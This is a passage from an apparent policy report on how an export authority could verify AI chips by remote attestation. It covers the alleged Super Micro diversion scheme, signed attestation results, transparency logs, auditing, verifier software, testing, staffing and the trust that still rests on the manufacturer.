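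Some of the replicas then reappeared at a Commerce Department inspection, according to the indictment. Before the inspectors arrived, the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and another man allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that the manager allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so the buyer would seem to have enough data-centre space for its purchases.

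Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and that the manager had not appeared in court by then. Prosecutors added another defendant, Shuwei Shao, on 8 December, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Sun's plea supports the account of his own part, but the charges against the others remain allegations.

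A replica can't sign a nonce, so an inspector who insisted on powering up a few servers would have exposed the scheme quickly. If half the boxes in a warehouse hold replicas, a random sample of five has a 97% chance of including at least one. The inspector has to choose the boxes and may have to move the servers somewhere with enough electricity to run them.

Remote attestation alone would have been less decisive. The servers were supposedly in storage, so the authority would have expected no reports from them and would have received none. It could still have set a deadline. For example, the licence could have given the buyer 60 days from delivery either to obtain a valid first report from every chip or to declare the chip in storage and open to inspection. Prosecutors allege that servers worth about $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, three months before the manufacturer's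 audit and seven months before the government's inspection. Under that deadline, the authority would have had to ask about those servers by mid-July.

An inspection can also catch an operator who passes every remote check by forwarding the nonces to chips in China, because a visitor would find empty racks or replicas. Even a visitor with no list of serial numbers might notice that the building was too small for the chips it supposedly held. To rule out forwarding, the inspector should disconnect a server from all networks, start it from a drive the authority supplied, and challenge the chips directly. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that inspectors check the credentials of everyone who meets them, because one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

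## Signing, recording and auditing the results

An operator who loses a licence over a failed check may take the authority to court two years later. By then the chip will probably be running different firmware and the engineer who wrote the appraisal policy may have left, so the court will depend on what the authority recorded when it ran the check.

A licensing officer needs much less information than a court does. Because the verifier signs its results, the officer has to trust only the verifier, not every company whose chips it appraises, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. The officer's software checks one signature and shows the outcome. A judge, or a foreign government that suspects the authority of favouring its own exporters, will want to work out the verdict again from the evidence.

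### What a signed result has to contain

The IETF's general format for such statements is the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a signed list of named claims about a device. Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues define it for both evidence and results in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*. They set rules for common claims, such as requiring at least 64 random bits in a nonce, but don't specify how a verifier should reach a verdict. Each application has a profile, a document that fixes which claims its tokens must contain.

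*EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) is a draft specification for recording a verifier's verdicts as Entity Attestation Tokens (EATs). NVIDIA also returns its results as EATs, one overall token for each request and one for each device. The overall token contains a hash of each device's claims. An authority that copied this design could show a court the overall token and one GPU's token, and keep the results for the other seven GPUs in an eight-GPU server confidential.

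The table compares what an authority should record with what each format provides. The example is chip 417, the invented GPU that failed on record 9.

| Item | Record for chip 417 | Format by Fossati and colleagues | NVIDIA's GPU claims, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Pseudonym 7F3A | No set field | Permanent device ID |
| Time of issue | 14:00:04 | Required | Not listed |
| Nonce | The 32 bytes sent at 14:00:00 | Optional | Included |
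| Policy version | Export policy 12 | Optional | Not listed |
| Manufacturer's data | Hashes of both manifests and the revocation list | No set field | Driver and VBIOS versions, certificate status |
| Verifier software | Build 3.4.1 | Required | Version of the claims format only |
| Outcome | Undetermined | Required, four levels | True or false |
| Reasons | Record 9: expected 5e21, received b70c | Codes, unless the requester declines them | One result per check |

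(NVIDIA's list covers the contents of its claims. Tokens of this kind usually have a time of issue as well.)

Neither format requires everything a court would need, so the authority should write its own profile and make all eight items compulsory. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, comes closer for GPUs. It has a field for the name of each manifest, though a hash would be better because NVIDIA could replace a file and keep its name. The draft also adds a claim for the purpose of the check, which stops anyone from reusing a result made for something else. An authority could label its results "export check".

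The reasons don't fit in the standard codes. In the scheme by Voit and colleagues, for example, 97 under "hardware" means that the verifier doesn't recognise hardware or firmware that it should. Each category holds only one number, so chip 417's two hashes need a separate field. Version 1.0 of the claims from NVIDIA's remote service had such a field, which listed each mismatched record with both values, but version 3.0 gives only "success" or "fail" for the whole comparison.

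The overall status can also mislead. In the draft by Fossati and colleagues, the overall status can't be better than the worst individual claim, yet one example is "affirming" although the verifier reached no verdict in several categories. In the sample token by Kostal and colleagues, a GPU is "affirming" although the verifier found no reference values for its fuses and some of its firmware. Both examples are illustrative, but software that read only the overall status would pass such a chip. The authority's profile should set the status to "none" whenever a required check has no verdict.

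### Pseudonyms and expiry dates

A permanent device ID lets anyone who collects results follow a chip from owner to owner. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth and Tschofenig, 2026) warns that a malicious verifier or relying party could use attestation to extract stable identifiers like this one.

A pseudonym for the chip is safer in results that leave the authority. A plain hash of the serial number would be a poor pseudonym, since anyone with a list of serial numbers could hash them all and look for a match. The authority should use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, with a different key for each recipient. A foreign customs service could then recognise a chip it had seen before, but couldn't match its records with another country's.

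The raw evidence raises the same problem. Fossati and colleagues let a verifier include it in the result for auditors, but recommend an option to leave it out for privacy. The authority can put a hash of the evidence in the result and keep the evidence itself in its archive. If each check produced 10 kilobytes of evidence and certificates, the archive would grow by less than four gigabytes a year at 1,000 chips a day.

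The draft makes an expiry date optional, but software that follows the draft must refuse an expired result. This rule suits an officer about to approve a shipment, but not a court examining what the officer knew in 2026. The profile should therefore say that an expired result cannot be used for new decisions but can still be used to review past ones.

### Looking after the signing key

Anyone with the authority's private key can sign a pass for any chip. The authority should generate the key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs data without ever releasing the key. A hacker who breaks into the verifier then can't copy the key, but can still use the module to sign false verdicts. Someone outside the verifier's team should therefore compare the module's own count of signatures with the number of recorded results.

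Requiring several officials to approve every signature would be safer but impractical at 1,000 signatures a day. The usual compromise is two levels of keys. An offline master key certifies an everyday key for three months at a time. Five officials from different offices each hold a smart card, and any three of them together can use the master key. Two corrupt officials can't use it on their own, and the authority can still use it if two cards are lost.

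The authority can split control of the everyday signatures between two departments, each running a verifier on its own machine and checking the same evidence. A verdict counts only if both departments sign it, so an intruder would have to take over both machines to pass a bad chip.

Every three months the authority creates a new everyday key and destroys the old private key. It has to keep the old public keys available, because somebody may want to check a 2026 result in 2040. NVIDIA publishes the keys that validate its tokens at a public web address, and the authority could do the same with its own keys, including the retired ones.

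Suppose someone steals the everyday key on 3 June and the authority finds out on 20 June. The thief can sign a result dated 12 April, and the signature will look the same as a genuine one. Once the key has leaked, the date inside a signed result no longer proves when it was signed. The authority needs other proof that its older results existed before the theft, which a log can provide.

The authority can rerun the about 17,000 appraisals from the 17 days after the theft using stored evidence, without contacting the chips again, and sign the verdicts with a new key. The thief can't forge the chips' evidence because the stolen key is the authority's, not the chips'.

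### A log that nobody can quietly edit

A transparency log is an append-only public record that uses a tree of hashes so that its operator can't alter or remove entries without detection. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

In a log with eight records, hashing each record gives the hashes A to H. Hashing these in pairs gives AB, CD, EF and GH, and hashing those in pairs gives ABCD and EFGH. Hashing these two together gives a single hash, the root, which the authority signs and publishes. Changing any record would change the root.

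To prove that the record behind hash C is in the log, the authority provides the record and the hashes D, AB and EFGH. Anyone can then check the proof as follows.

1. Hash the record to get C.
2. Hash C with D to get CD.
3. Hash AB with CD to get ABCD.
4. Hash ABCD with EFGH and compare the answer with the published root.

If the root hash computed from a record and its proof matches the log's root hash, the record is in the log. The proof for a full Merkle tree of *n* records needs log₂ *n* hashes, so doubling the number of records adds only one hash. For 1,048,576 records, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. An authority that checked 1,000 chips a day would take almost three years to log that many records.

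A similar proof shows that nobody has changed earlier records. If the log held four records yesterday and holds eight today, yesterday's root was ABCD and today's root combines ABCD with EFGH. Anyone who kept yesterday's root needs only EFGH to confirm that the first four records are unchanged.

The log also dates the evidence. A result must be older than the first published root that covers it. If the verifier mixes the latest published root into each nonce, the chip's signature must be newer than that root. A foreign government can then check roughly when the chip signed without relying on the authority's clock.

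### Witnesses

The tree alone doesn't stop the authority from keeping two logs. It could show an exporter a log in which a chip passed and show a court another log in which the same chip failed. Each log would have its own signed root, and its proofs would be valid against that root.

Outside witnesses prevent the authority from passing off two conflicting versions of the log as the same one. Each witness remembers the last root it signed. When the authority sends a new root, the witness asks for proof that the new log extends the old one, and signs only if the proof is valid. Once a witness has signed a root from one version, the authority can't produce a valid proof for the other. Officers, courts and foreign governments should reject any root without enough witness signatures.

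The number of signatures required determines how many witnesses would have to sign both of two conflicting roots. With five witnesses and four required signatures, at least three would have to sign both, because the two roots would need eight signatures between them. If only two signatures were required, the authority could show one version to two honest witnesses and the other version to two more, and none of the four would notice.

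Good witnesses have little reason to collude. A national audit office, a university, an exporters' association and two partner governments would make a reasonable set. A witness handles only hashes, so its work is light, but its signature doesn't mean that a verdict is correct.

### Signatures that must last

A court may need to check a 2026 result in the 2040s, when a quantum computer might be able to forge today's common signatures. The American standards agency NIST (2026) assessed recent research by Anthropic and said in December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also urged organisations to adopt them faster. The authority and its witnesses should therefore sign with ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature method, from the start.

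In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The inference is based on a warning from the National Security Agency, which hasn't said this itself. Even so, it would be unwise to build a new service on P-256, which Fossati and colleagues use in their sample code.

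The authority can't change how existing chips sign their evidence, but it can log a hash of the evidence now. If somebody forges a chip's signature in 2041, the hash of the forged evidence won't be in the tree that the witnesses signed in 2026.

### Keeping fleet sizes and sites confidential

A public log of verdicts would let competitors see how many chips each company has and where they are. Instead of verdicts, the log can hold commitments, each of which is a hash of a record together with a salt, a random number that the authority generates for that record and keeps secret.

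Without the salt, people could guess the record behind a hash. An operator, for example, knows its own chip, the nonce and the time of the check, so it could write "pass" and "fail" versions of the record, try a few values for the other fields, and see which version's hash matches. It might learn that it was under suspicion before an unannounced inspection. A 32-byte salt makes such guessing infeasible.

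To prove one record to a court, the authority reveals the record, its salt and the hashes that lead to the root. The other records stay hidden, and the authority can't pass off a different record as the one it committed to. But a corrupt official could log both a pass and a fail for the same check, then reveal whichever was convenient. Every record therefore needs the serial number of its challenge, and an auditor with access to the whole archive has to look for duplicate serial numbers.

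The number of entries also reveals roughly how many chips the authority checks, since a log that grows by 1,000 entries a day probably covers about 1,000 chips. To hide this, the authority can build a private tree from each hour's records and publish only that tree's root, so the public log always grows by 24 entries a day. A proof would still indicate the fleet's size, because ten hashes within the private tree imply between 513 and 1,024 records. The authority can prevent this by adding dummy entries to make every hourly tree the same size.

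Because of this secrecy, the public log would look the same if the authority stopped checking chips altogether. Someone with access to the real records therefore has to count them.

### Rerunning past cases

The log shows that a record hasn't changed, but it doesn't show that the authority's original verdict was right. The draft by Voit and colleagues does not cover proof of how a verifier reached its verdict. The authority can provide that proof by archiving every input and letting an auditor repeat the appraisal.

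1. The auditor waits until the quarter has ended and the witnesses have signed its last root.
2. A public event that nobody controls, such as the next national lottery draw, selects the cases. An official who could predict the sample would falsify only the others.
3. For each case, the authority supplies the record, its salt, the evidence, the manufacturer's files, the policy and the verifier software, all in the versions named in the record.
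4. The auditor confirms that the record is in the log and that the files match their recorded hashes.
5. The auditor reruns the appraisal with the verifier's clock set to the original time, since many of the certificates will have expired, and compares the outcome and reasons.

Suppose the quarter produced 90,000 results. If officials altered 1% of them, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered result. But a corrupt official might change only the 40 results that matter to one smuggler, and a sample of that size would have about a one-in-eight chance of including any of them.

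The authority's internal auditor should rerun all 90,000 appraisals, since at one second each this would take a single computer only 25 hours. Sampling is more useful for outsiders, such as a foreign government that may see only a few hundred records, and for cases that a person has to read.

The auditor should also compare challenges with results. An official could challenge a bad chip repeatedly until a fault or a favour produced a pass, then record only that pass. To expose this, the authority has to log every challenge before sending it, and then log the response or the lack of one.

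| What went wrong | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| An official changed a fail to a pass | The rerun gives a fail |
| An official kept only the favourable result | Challenges with no recorded outcome |
| The verifier has a bug | The same wrong verdict, unless the auditor also uses independently written software |
| The manufacturer published a false reference value | The same pass as before |
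| The authority never challenged a registered chip | Nothing to rerun, but a gap when compared with the register |
| A chip was never on the register | Nothing |

A rerun can't expose false manufacturer data because it uses the same data. Logging the manufacturer's files makes it harder for the manufacturer to give one authority a different version, but a false value that everyone receives will still pass.

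An operator who appeals can use the same archive. The operator's computer relayed the evidence, so the operator can keep a copy and produce it if the authority's copy goes missing. The chip's signature would reveal any change to either copy. If the policy must stay secret, a court-appointed expert can do the rerun and report only the outcome and the reasons.

The expert may get two different answers even if nobody made a mistake. If NVIDIA revoked a chip's certificate on a Tuesday, Monday's evidence passes when checked against Monday's files but fails against Tuesday's. A court deciding whether an officer was right to release a shipment on Monday needs the result from Monday's files. To decide whether the operator really had the chip that day, it also needs to know about the revocation.

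## Building, testing and staffing the service

An authority could run a verifier for a million chips on a computer that fits under a desk. Most of the cost would be paying people to write and test the software and find out why chips fail.

### Computing and storage

A million chips is a realistic number for a large exporter. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that American rules issued in January 2026 would let Chinese buyers purchase almost a million NVIDIA H200 GPUs.

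If the authority checks each chip once a day, it has to appraise about 12 a second. Each appraisal requires checking five signatures, one on each of the four certificates below the root and one on the report. That makes about 58 checks a second, and one core of an ordinary processor can do hundreds. The manifests add little work, because the verifier can check a manifest's signature once and then use the manifest for every chip with that firmware.

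If each check leaves a record of 10 kilobytes, the archive grows by about 3.7 terabytes a year. Fifteen years of records would take up about 55 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. The incoming evidence needs less than one megabit per second, far less than an ordinary home internet connection can carry.

The authority should still have a second machine at another site. If the verifier is down all day, nobody can make up that day's checks later, because a report signed today doesn't show that the operator had the chip yesterday.

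Investigating failed checks takes far more work than running the checks. If the service runs a million checks a day and 0.1% of them wrongly flag a chip, staff will have 1,000 false flags to investigate daily.

### Three ways to get the software

The quickest option is to adopt NVIDIA's local verifier, an open-source Python program. The authority would have to split it in two, so that only the part that collects evidence runs at the site. NVIDIA also discourages running the program on its own in production and recommends a larger software kit built around it.

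An authority that adopts this program also adopts NVIDIA's view of what needs checking, which has changed over time. NVIDIA's release notes show that the verifier began comparing the firmware identity in the report with the one in the chip's certificates only in version 1.3.0, apparently in March 2024. This check detects altered firmware presented as an approved version. The notes mention the change in one line, between a minor documentation update and a new setting for a web address. Earlier versions gave a pass or a fail without this check, and the verdict would not have shown that it was missing.

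Maintaining the service is also a burden. NVIDIA published eight software releases in the seven months up to 11 April 2025. One changed the structure of the results, and another split them into finer claims. A release on 6 December added an option to accept certificates on hold, and another three days later fixed how the software set that option. An authority could stay on an old version to avoid unexpected changes, but it would miss the fixes for security vulnerabilities that some releases included.

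The authority could also adapt a verifier that no single chipmaker controls, such as Veraison, an open-source project run under an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium. Veraison handles common tasks, such as storing reference values and signing results, and uses plug-ins for different kinds of evidence. This suits an authority that also has to check AMD's and Intel's processors. The authority would still need a well-tested plug-in for each GPU model, and it would have to convert NVIDIA's GPU manifests from XML to Veraison's format. The consortium's members include chipmakers, but anyone can inspect and change the code.

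The most independent option is to write a second implementation from the public specifications. NVIDIA's evidence and manifests both follow published industry standards, so an outside team can read them without copying NVIDIA's code. The standards don't cover everything, though. If the team can't tell whether a record should count, it will probably check what NVIDIA's program does, and may copy a mistake.

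AI coding tools can write most of such a program quickly, which makes this option cheaper than it used to be, but working out what the program should do is still slow. Having one AI model write both of the authority's verifiers from the same documents would be a mistake, because both could contain the same misreading.

The figures in this table are rough estimates for one or two GPU generations.

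| Option | Dependence on the manufacturer | Time to build | Engineers for upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's verifier | NVIDIA decides what to check and when the code changes | 1–3 months | 1 |
| Adapted Veraison | NVIDIA's documentation, and perhaps its plug-in code | 4–9 months | 1–2 |
| Second implementation | NVIDIA's documentation | 6–12 months | 2–3 |

The best starting point is probably to use an adapted version of Veraison for the official verdict and also run NVIDIA's program on the same evidence. If the two disagree, the verdict should be undetermined until an engineer knows why. A second implementation would be most useful to the auditor who reruns past cases.

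### The voting-machine checker that passed a missing file

American election officials have a similar task. When a voting machine arrives, they compare hashes of its software with hashes of the version that the federal Election Assistance Commission certified. In August 2020 Brian Mechler, an examiner for the state of Texas, tried the procedure that the supplier Election Systems & Software (ES&S) had written for its machines, and he described the test in *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0* (Mechler, 2020).

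The procedure uses two USB drives. One holds the software exported from the voting equipment, and the other holds ES&S's checking scripts and the file of trusted hashes. Mechler overlooked the instruction to copy the trusted hashes onto the second drive, so the script had nothing to compare the machine's hashes with. It printed an error because it couldn't find the file, and then printed a message saying that the firmware matched.

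The script compared files using diff, a standard program that prints the differences between them, and reported a match if diff printed none. But diff sends error messages through a separate channel, which the script ignored, so it reported a missing file as a match. Mechler points out that diff also returns a number when it finishes: 0 if the files are the same, 1 if they differ, and 2 if something went wrong. A script that accepted only 0 would have caught the problem. The scripts for ES&S's other scanners and voting devices had the same bug.

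Federal certification had missed the problem. *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, finds this unsurprising because testers naturally concentrate on whether a system works when used as intended. Leaving out the file is not an intended use, so such testing would be unlikely to cover it.

ES&S's staff had also been running the check for some of their customers, which Mechler called "at best, a conflict of interest". Zero Day's *Voting's Hash Problem* reports that a Texas examiner compared the practice to a fox guarding the hen house. The same objection applies to a chipmaker that appraises its own chips. However, the check could also go wrong when ES&S's customers ran it themselves, because the script was faulty.

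Mechler found a different weakness in the procedure for the computers that manage elections. Officials recorded hashes just after installation and compared later hashes with them. This could reveal changes since installation, but couldn't show that the installed software was the certified version. An export authority has the same weakness whenever it records an unpublished value at a chip's first check and only looks for changes afterwards.

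He still recommended certifying the system and urged counties to have two people do the check. He warned that he wouldn't recommend future ES&S releases unless the process improved substantially.

A verifier could easily pass a chip by mistake when a manifest is missing, a revocation list is empty or a report has no measurement records. To prevent this, every verdict should start as undetermined and become a pass only when each required check has reported success. The verifier should also record how many measurements it compared. If it normally compares dozens for an H100 and one day compares none, the chip shouldn't pass.

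### Testing with good and faulty evidence

The authority needs two collections of test evidence, one that the verifier should always accept and one that it should always reject. Without the first, a verifier that rejected everything would pass every test.

The authority can collect good evidence by buying a few GPUs of each model and recording their reports under every combination of driver and VBIOS that it expects to see. It needs every model because a bug can affect only one. For example, NVIDIA's release notes mention a fault in how its verifier for eight-GPU servers handled the H800, the version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China, and testing with only H100 reports wouldn't have revealed it.

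Faulty evidence for testing the verifier is harder to make than it seems. A tester might change one measurement in a genuine report to see whether the verifier detects it. The change breaks the chip's signature, so the verifier rejects the report before it compares any measurements. The test appears to succeed, but it would give the same result if the verifier had no comparison step.

To test the checks that follow signature verification, the authority needs faulty reports with valid signatures. It can create its own test root certificate, issue a chain of certificates beneath it, and write a program that imitates a GPU and signs reports containing whatever faults the tester wants. The real verifier must never accept this test root, so the authority should regularly send the verifier a report from the imitation GPU and confirm that the report is rejected.

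Each faulty report should contain only one fault, and the tester should check the stated reason as well as the verdict.

| Fault | Correct verdict and reason |
|---|---|
| Nonce from an earlier check | Fail: wrong nonce |
| Invented root certificate | Fail: chain doesn't end in the authority's root |
| Chip certificate revoked | Fail: revoked |
| Chip certificate on hold | Undetermined: on hold |
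| One byte changed after signing | Fail: bad signature |
| Firmware identity differs from the certificate's | Fail: identities don't match |
| One measurement changed before signing | Fail: record number, with both values |
| Manifest missing or empty | Undetermined: no reference values |
| Measurement that the verifier doesn't recognise | Undetermined: record unchecked |
| Genuine chip that isn't on the register | Undetermined: unregistered |

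The authority also has to look for gaps in its tests. An engineer can switch off the verifier's checks one at a time and rerun all the tests after each change. If no result changes, no test covers that check. This would have exposed a test collection that ignored the firmware identity, but only if the verifier checked the firmware identity in the first place. Somebody therefore has to list the required checks from the specifications before looking at any program.

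Before installing a new version of the verification software, the authority can rerun a month of stored evidence through it and compare the verdicts with the old ones. An engineer should be able to explain every difference. A million chips produce 30 million reports a month, but checking a random day's worth would catch most problems.

The working service needs tests too, because a setting can change after installation. The authority could keep a few GPUs of its own on the register, one of them deliberately in debug mode, and challenge them along with everyone else's. If the GPU in debug mode ever passes, staff should stop issuing verdicts until they know why.

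### How many people it takes

These ranges are estimates for an authority that checks a million chips every day. They depend on the assumptions given here because no published benchmark exists for such a service.

| Role | Work | People |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier engineers | Maintain the software and build the tests | 4–6 |
| Reference-data specialists | Collect the manufacturers' files, follow their advisories and query unexplained values | 1–2 |
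| Operations and security staff | Run the machines, the archive and the signing keys | 3–4 |
| Register staff | Record new chips, moves and replacements | 2–3 |
| Case analysts | Find out why chips fail or don't respond | 4–8 |
| Policy and legal staff | Write the appraisal policy and handle appeals | 1–2 |
| Internal auditors, outside the team | Rerun past cases and compare them with the register | 1–2 |
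| **Total** | | **16–27** |

The number of analysts needed depends most on the number of false alarms. Suppose there are 1,000 a day and a repeat challenge clears 80% of them, leaving 200. If these fall into groups of about 20 with the same cause at the same site, analysts have ten cases a day, or 3,650 a year. At two to four hours each, that is full-time work for four to eight people. If a bad driver release pushed the false-alarm rate to 1% and the groups didn't get larger, the authority would need 40 to 80 analysts. An engineer who groups the failures correctly can therefore save more work than several extra analysts could do.

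Keeping the register current would also take staff time. At the replacement rate Avellar and Grunewald cite, staff would have to record about 12 replacements a day. If they fell a month behind, hundreds of lawful chips would appear missing or unregistered.

The estimate leaves out inspectors and the embassy staff who would receive chips under return requests. Avellar and Grunewald point out that embassies would need secure storage, standard procedures, and people trained to recognise swapped serial numbers and replicas. They suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

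A recent American budget request gives an idea of the cost. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), July testimony by the head of BIS, requested $11.7 million to add 38 engineers and technical experts. That is about $308,000 per position, which presumably covers more than salary. At that rate, a team of 16 to 27 would cost about $5 million to $8 million a year, or $5 to $8 per chip.

### What the US export bureau can afford

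BIS could pay for such a team out of its existing budget, though it would have to take the money from something else. Congress gave the bureau $235 million for fiscal year 2026, and the administration has requested $450 million for 2027, according to Torres (2026) in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The verifier team would cost 2% to 4% of the 2026 budget.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not get the whole increase. The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill would give it $414.2 million, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. For fiscal year 2026, BIS requested $303 million in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), and Congress provided $68 million less.

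Most of the new money would go to enforcement. Kessler wants to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and increase the number of enforcement officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. He told Congress that his enforcement staff have more cases and leads than they can handle. A verifier would initially add to this backlog, generating leads faster than staff could investigate them. More investigators would help BIS act on its findings.

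The bureau has difficulty with workforce planning as well as money. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that BIS had grown from 403 funded positions to 585 over twelve years without a long-term workforce plan. The bureau works out its staffing needs one year at a time, as part of its budget request, and last planned for the whole organisation in 2016. Planning this way suits a verifier poorly, because it needs the same few specialists every year. If Congress cut two engineers' posts, the software could fall behind NVIDIA's changes within months.

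Avellar and Grunewald also describe the bureau's technology as outdated, and don't expect $450 million to close the gap. They conclude that the most practical checks rely on private companies working alongside BIS, use existing technology and don't need large increases in government staff. For example, exporters could trace documents and investigate their customers, and auditors could visit sites.

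This is a good reason to share out the labour, but it does little to justify delegating the appraisal of chips. Inspecting twice as many data centres takes about twice as many inspectors, whereas appraising twice as many chips takes almost no extra work unless they fail. An understaffed bureau can therefore keep the appraisal more easily than any other part of the job. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods rely to some degree on documents or materials from the exporter or chip owner, who could falsify them. An independent appraisal based on the chip itself is most useful as a check on those documents and materials.

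Under the plan for location checks, the chipmakers would set up the servers that time the chips' replies, and each server would record the results. Even if BIS left the network to the chipmakers, it could require copies of the signed replies and timings, and run a few servers of its own for comparison.

### Pings and inspections

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has compared the cost of these location checks with the cost of sending people. Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote the study with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, describes it in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026).

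They first ruled out any method that was not verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They looked at physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, including timed location checks, often called pings. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The rest were not secure enough, and some had other failings too.

The team then simulated more than ten million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one convenient assumption about prices or smuggling rates, although all the scenarios share any flaws in the underlying model. Feldgoise also says pings have serious limitations and recommends inspections as a supplement,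 especially for following up suspicions.

Avellar and Grunewald rate random requests to return chips by post as highly effective, based on their own judgement. CSET rejects inspections by post as insufficiently secure, which is another reason for officials to attest each returned chip themselves.

Cheap remote checks also help the regulator decide where to send people. Tang and Tran report that members of a working group on chip controls saw location signals as a way to narrow the search in a market too large to monitor fully. They expected early versions to be accurate only to within a few hundred miles. Near a border, an error that large could lead analysts to flag lawful chips and miss diverted ones, so they would need to check the register and the site's history before sending anyone.

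### Accredited auditors or a shared agency

Private auditors could do much of the physical work. Exporters could pay them, so BIS wouldn't have to hire hundreds of inspectors. A local firm may also be better than a visiting official at judging whether a customer's paperwork is genuine. But an auditor who depends on the exporter for future business has a reason to be lenient, like the "friendly" auditor alleged in the Super Micro case.

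Accreditation alone wouldn't solve this, since the federal certification that missed ES&S's bug also used approved testing laboratories. The authority would have to choose the auditor for each visit, send the nonces itself, and appraise the evidence with its own verifier. It could test auditors by occasionally asking an operator to leave a replica server in a rack. An auditor who reported the replica as genuine would lose accreditation.

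A shared technical agency would address the high fixed cost of the verifier. An authority with only 10,000 chips would need very few analysts, but almost as many engineers as one with a million. At the low end of each range, and with one person handling both the register and the cases, it would need about 11 people, which at the American price would cost roughly $340 per chip per year.

Five such authorities would need about 55 people if each built its own service. They would need 23 if they shared one team of eight engineers, data specialists and operations staff, and each kept three people for the register and cases, policy, and auditing. Several departments within one country could share a service in the same way. In the United States, the standards agency NIST belongs to the same department as BIS and already employs cryptographers.

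If the five authorities share a verifier, a bug in it would affect all of them at once, and a corrupt employee at the shared agency could pass chips for any of them. An authority might also worry that the others would see its companies' data. Each authority should therefore keep its own register, appraisal policy and signing key, and use the shared agency for software, tests and collecting the manufacturers' files. Each could run the software on its own machine, since the computing costs so little.

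For most authorities, combining a shared engineering team with accredited auditors looks better than using either alone. BIS is large enough to have its own engineers, but it would still need the auditors.

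## What the regulator must still trust the manufacturer for

Once a regulator runs its own verifier, NVIDIA can no longer decide whether a chip passes. But NVIDIA still makes the chip and supplies almost everything the verifier compares it with. If the verifier's inputs are false, the verdicts it signs will be wrong.

Birkholz and colleagues call a component a "root of trust" if somebody has to vouch for it because nothing produces evidence about it. In an endorsement, a manufacturer can vouch that the device measures its firmware properly, starts the right code, protects its secrets and signs only what it should. One identity certificate can therefore contain several promises, and checking its signature shows only that NVIDIA made them.

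| What the authority relies on | What gets through if it fails | Could the authority notice? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates go only to real chips, and all are accounted for | A program posing as a chip | By inspecting or counting | A public log, registration by the authority |
| Nobody kept copies of device keys | A copy answering for an absent chip | Rarely | Keys generated inside the chip, fingerprints |
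| The boot code measures honestly | Any firmware, reported as approved | Hardly ever | Source review, laboratory tests |
| Each reference value matches the firmware it names | Unapproved firmware | Sometimes, by hashing the released file | Reproducible builds |
| Firmware-signing keys are safe | Altered firmware that chips will load | Often, from an unfamiliar hash | A log of all signed firmware |
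| Revocation is prompt | Anyone using a stolen key | Rarely | A duty to report suspicions, the authority's own block list |
| Publication continues | Nothing at first, but new firmware stays undetermined | At once | Licence conditions |
| No government compels a false endorsement | Any of the above | Rarely | Logs with witnesses in several countries |

### Certificates and device keys

Much of what the regulator must trust the manufacturer for happens in the factory. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways of giving a device its key. In one, the factory generates the key outside the device and copies it in. The key then exists unencrypted somewhere, protected by anything from a secure area within the silicon to a building with locked doors. Encrypting the key as it moves through the factory helps, but somebody then has to protect the encryption key.

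In the other approach, the device generates its own key and never releases the private half, so there is no copy to steal. The factory must still make sure the public key it certifies came from the chip. Otherwise an attacker could substitute a different public key and get a genuine certificate for it.

NVIDIA states that it never exposes the GPU's fused key to software, firmware or the host. That statement covers the finished chip, but a regulator would also want to know where the key was generated and whether the equipment that wrote it to the chip kept a record of it.

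A smuggler with a copy of chip 417's key could run a program at the licensed site that answers every challenge to the chip while the real chip trains models in another country. The program would also pass a timed location check because it runs nearby, whereas an operator who forwards nonces abroad would fail.

Issuing a false device certificate need not involve the company's management. For its switch trays, the networking units in a rack of servers, NVIDIA keeps an intermediate certificate authority at headquarters, but each manufacturing facility has several authorities of its own that certify individual devices (NVIDIA, 2026). The GPU's certificate chain has a provisioner certificate in the same position as those facility authorities. If NVIDIA's GPU factories are organised the same way, one corrupt employee with access to one provisioning machine might be enough.

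### Boot code and firmware-signing keys

The H100's first instructions are in read-only memory. If they recorded an approved hash no matter what they loaded, every later check would pass. NVIDIA can't change this code after manufacture, whether to add a backdoor or to fix a mistake.

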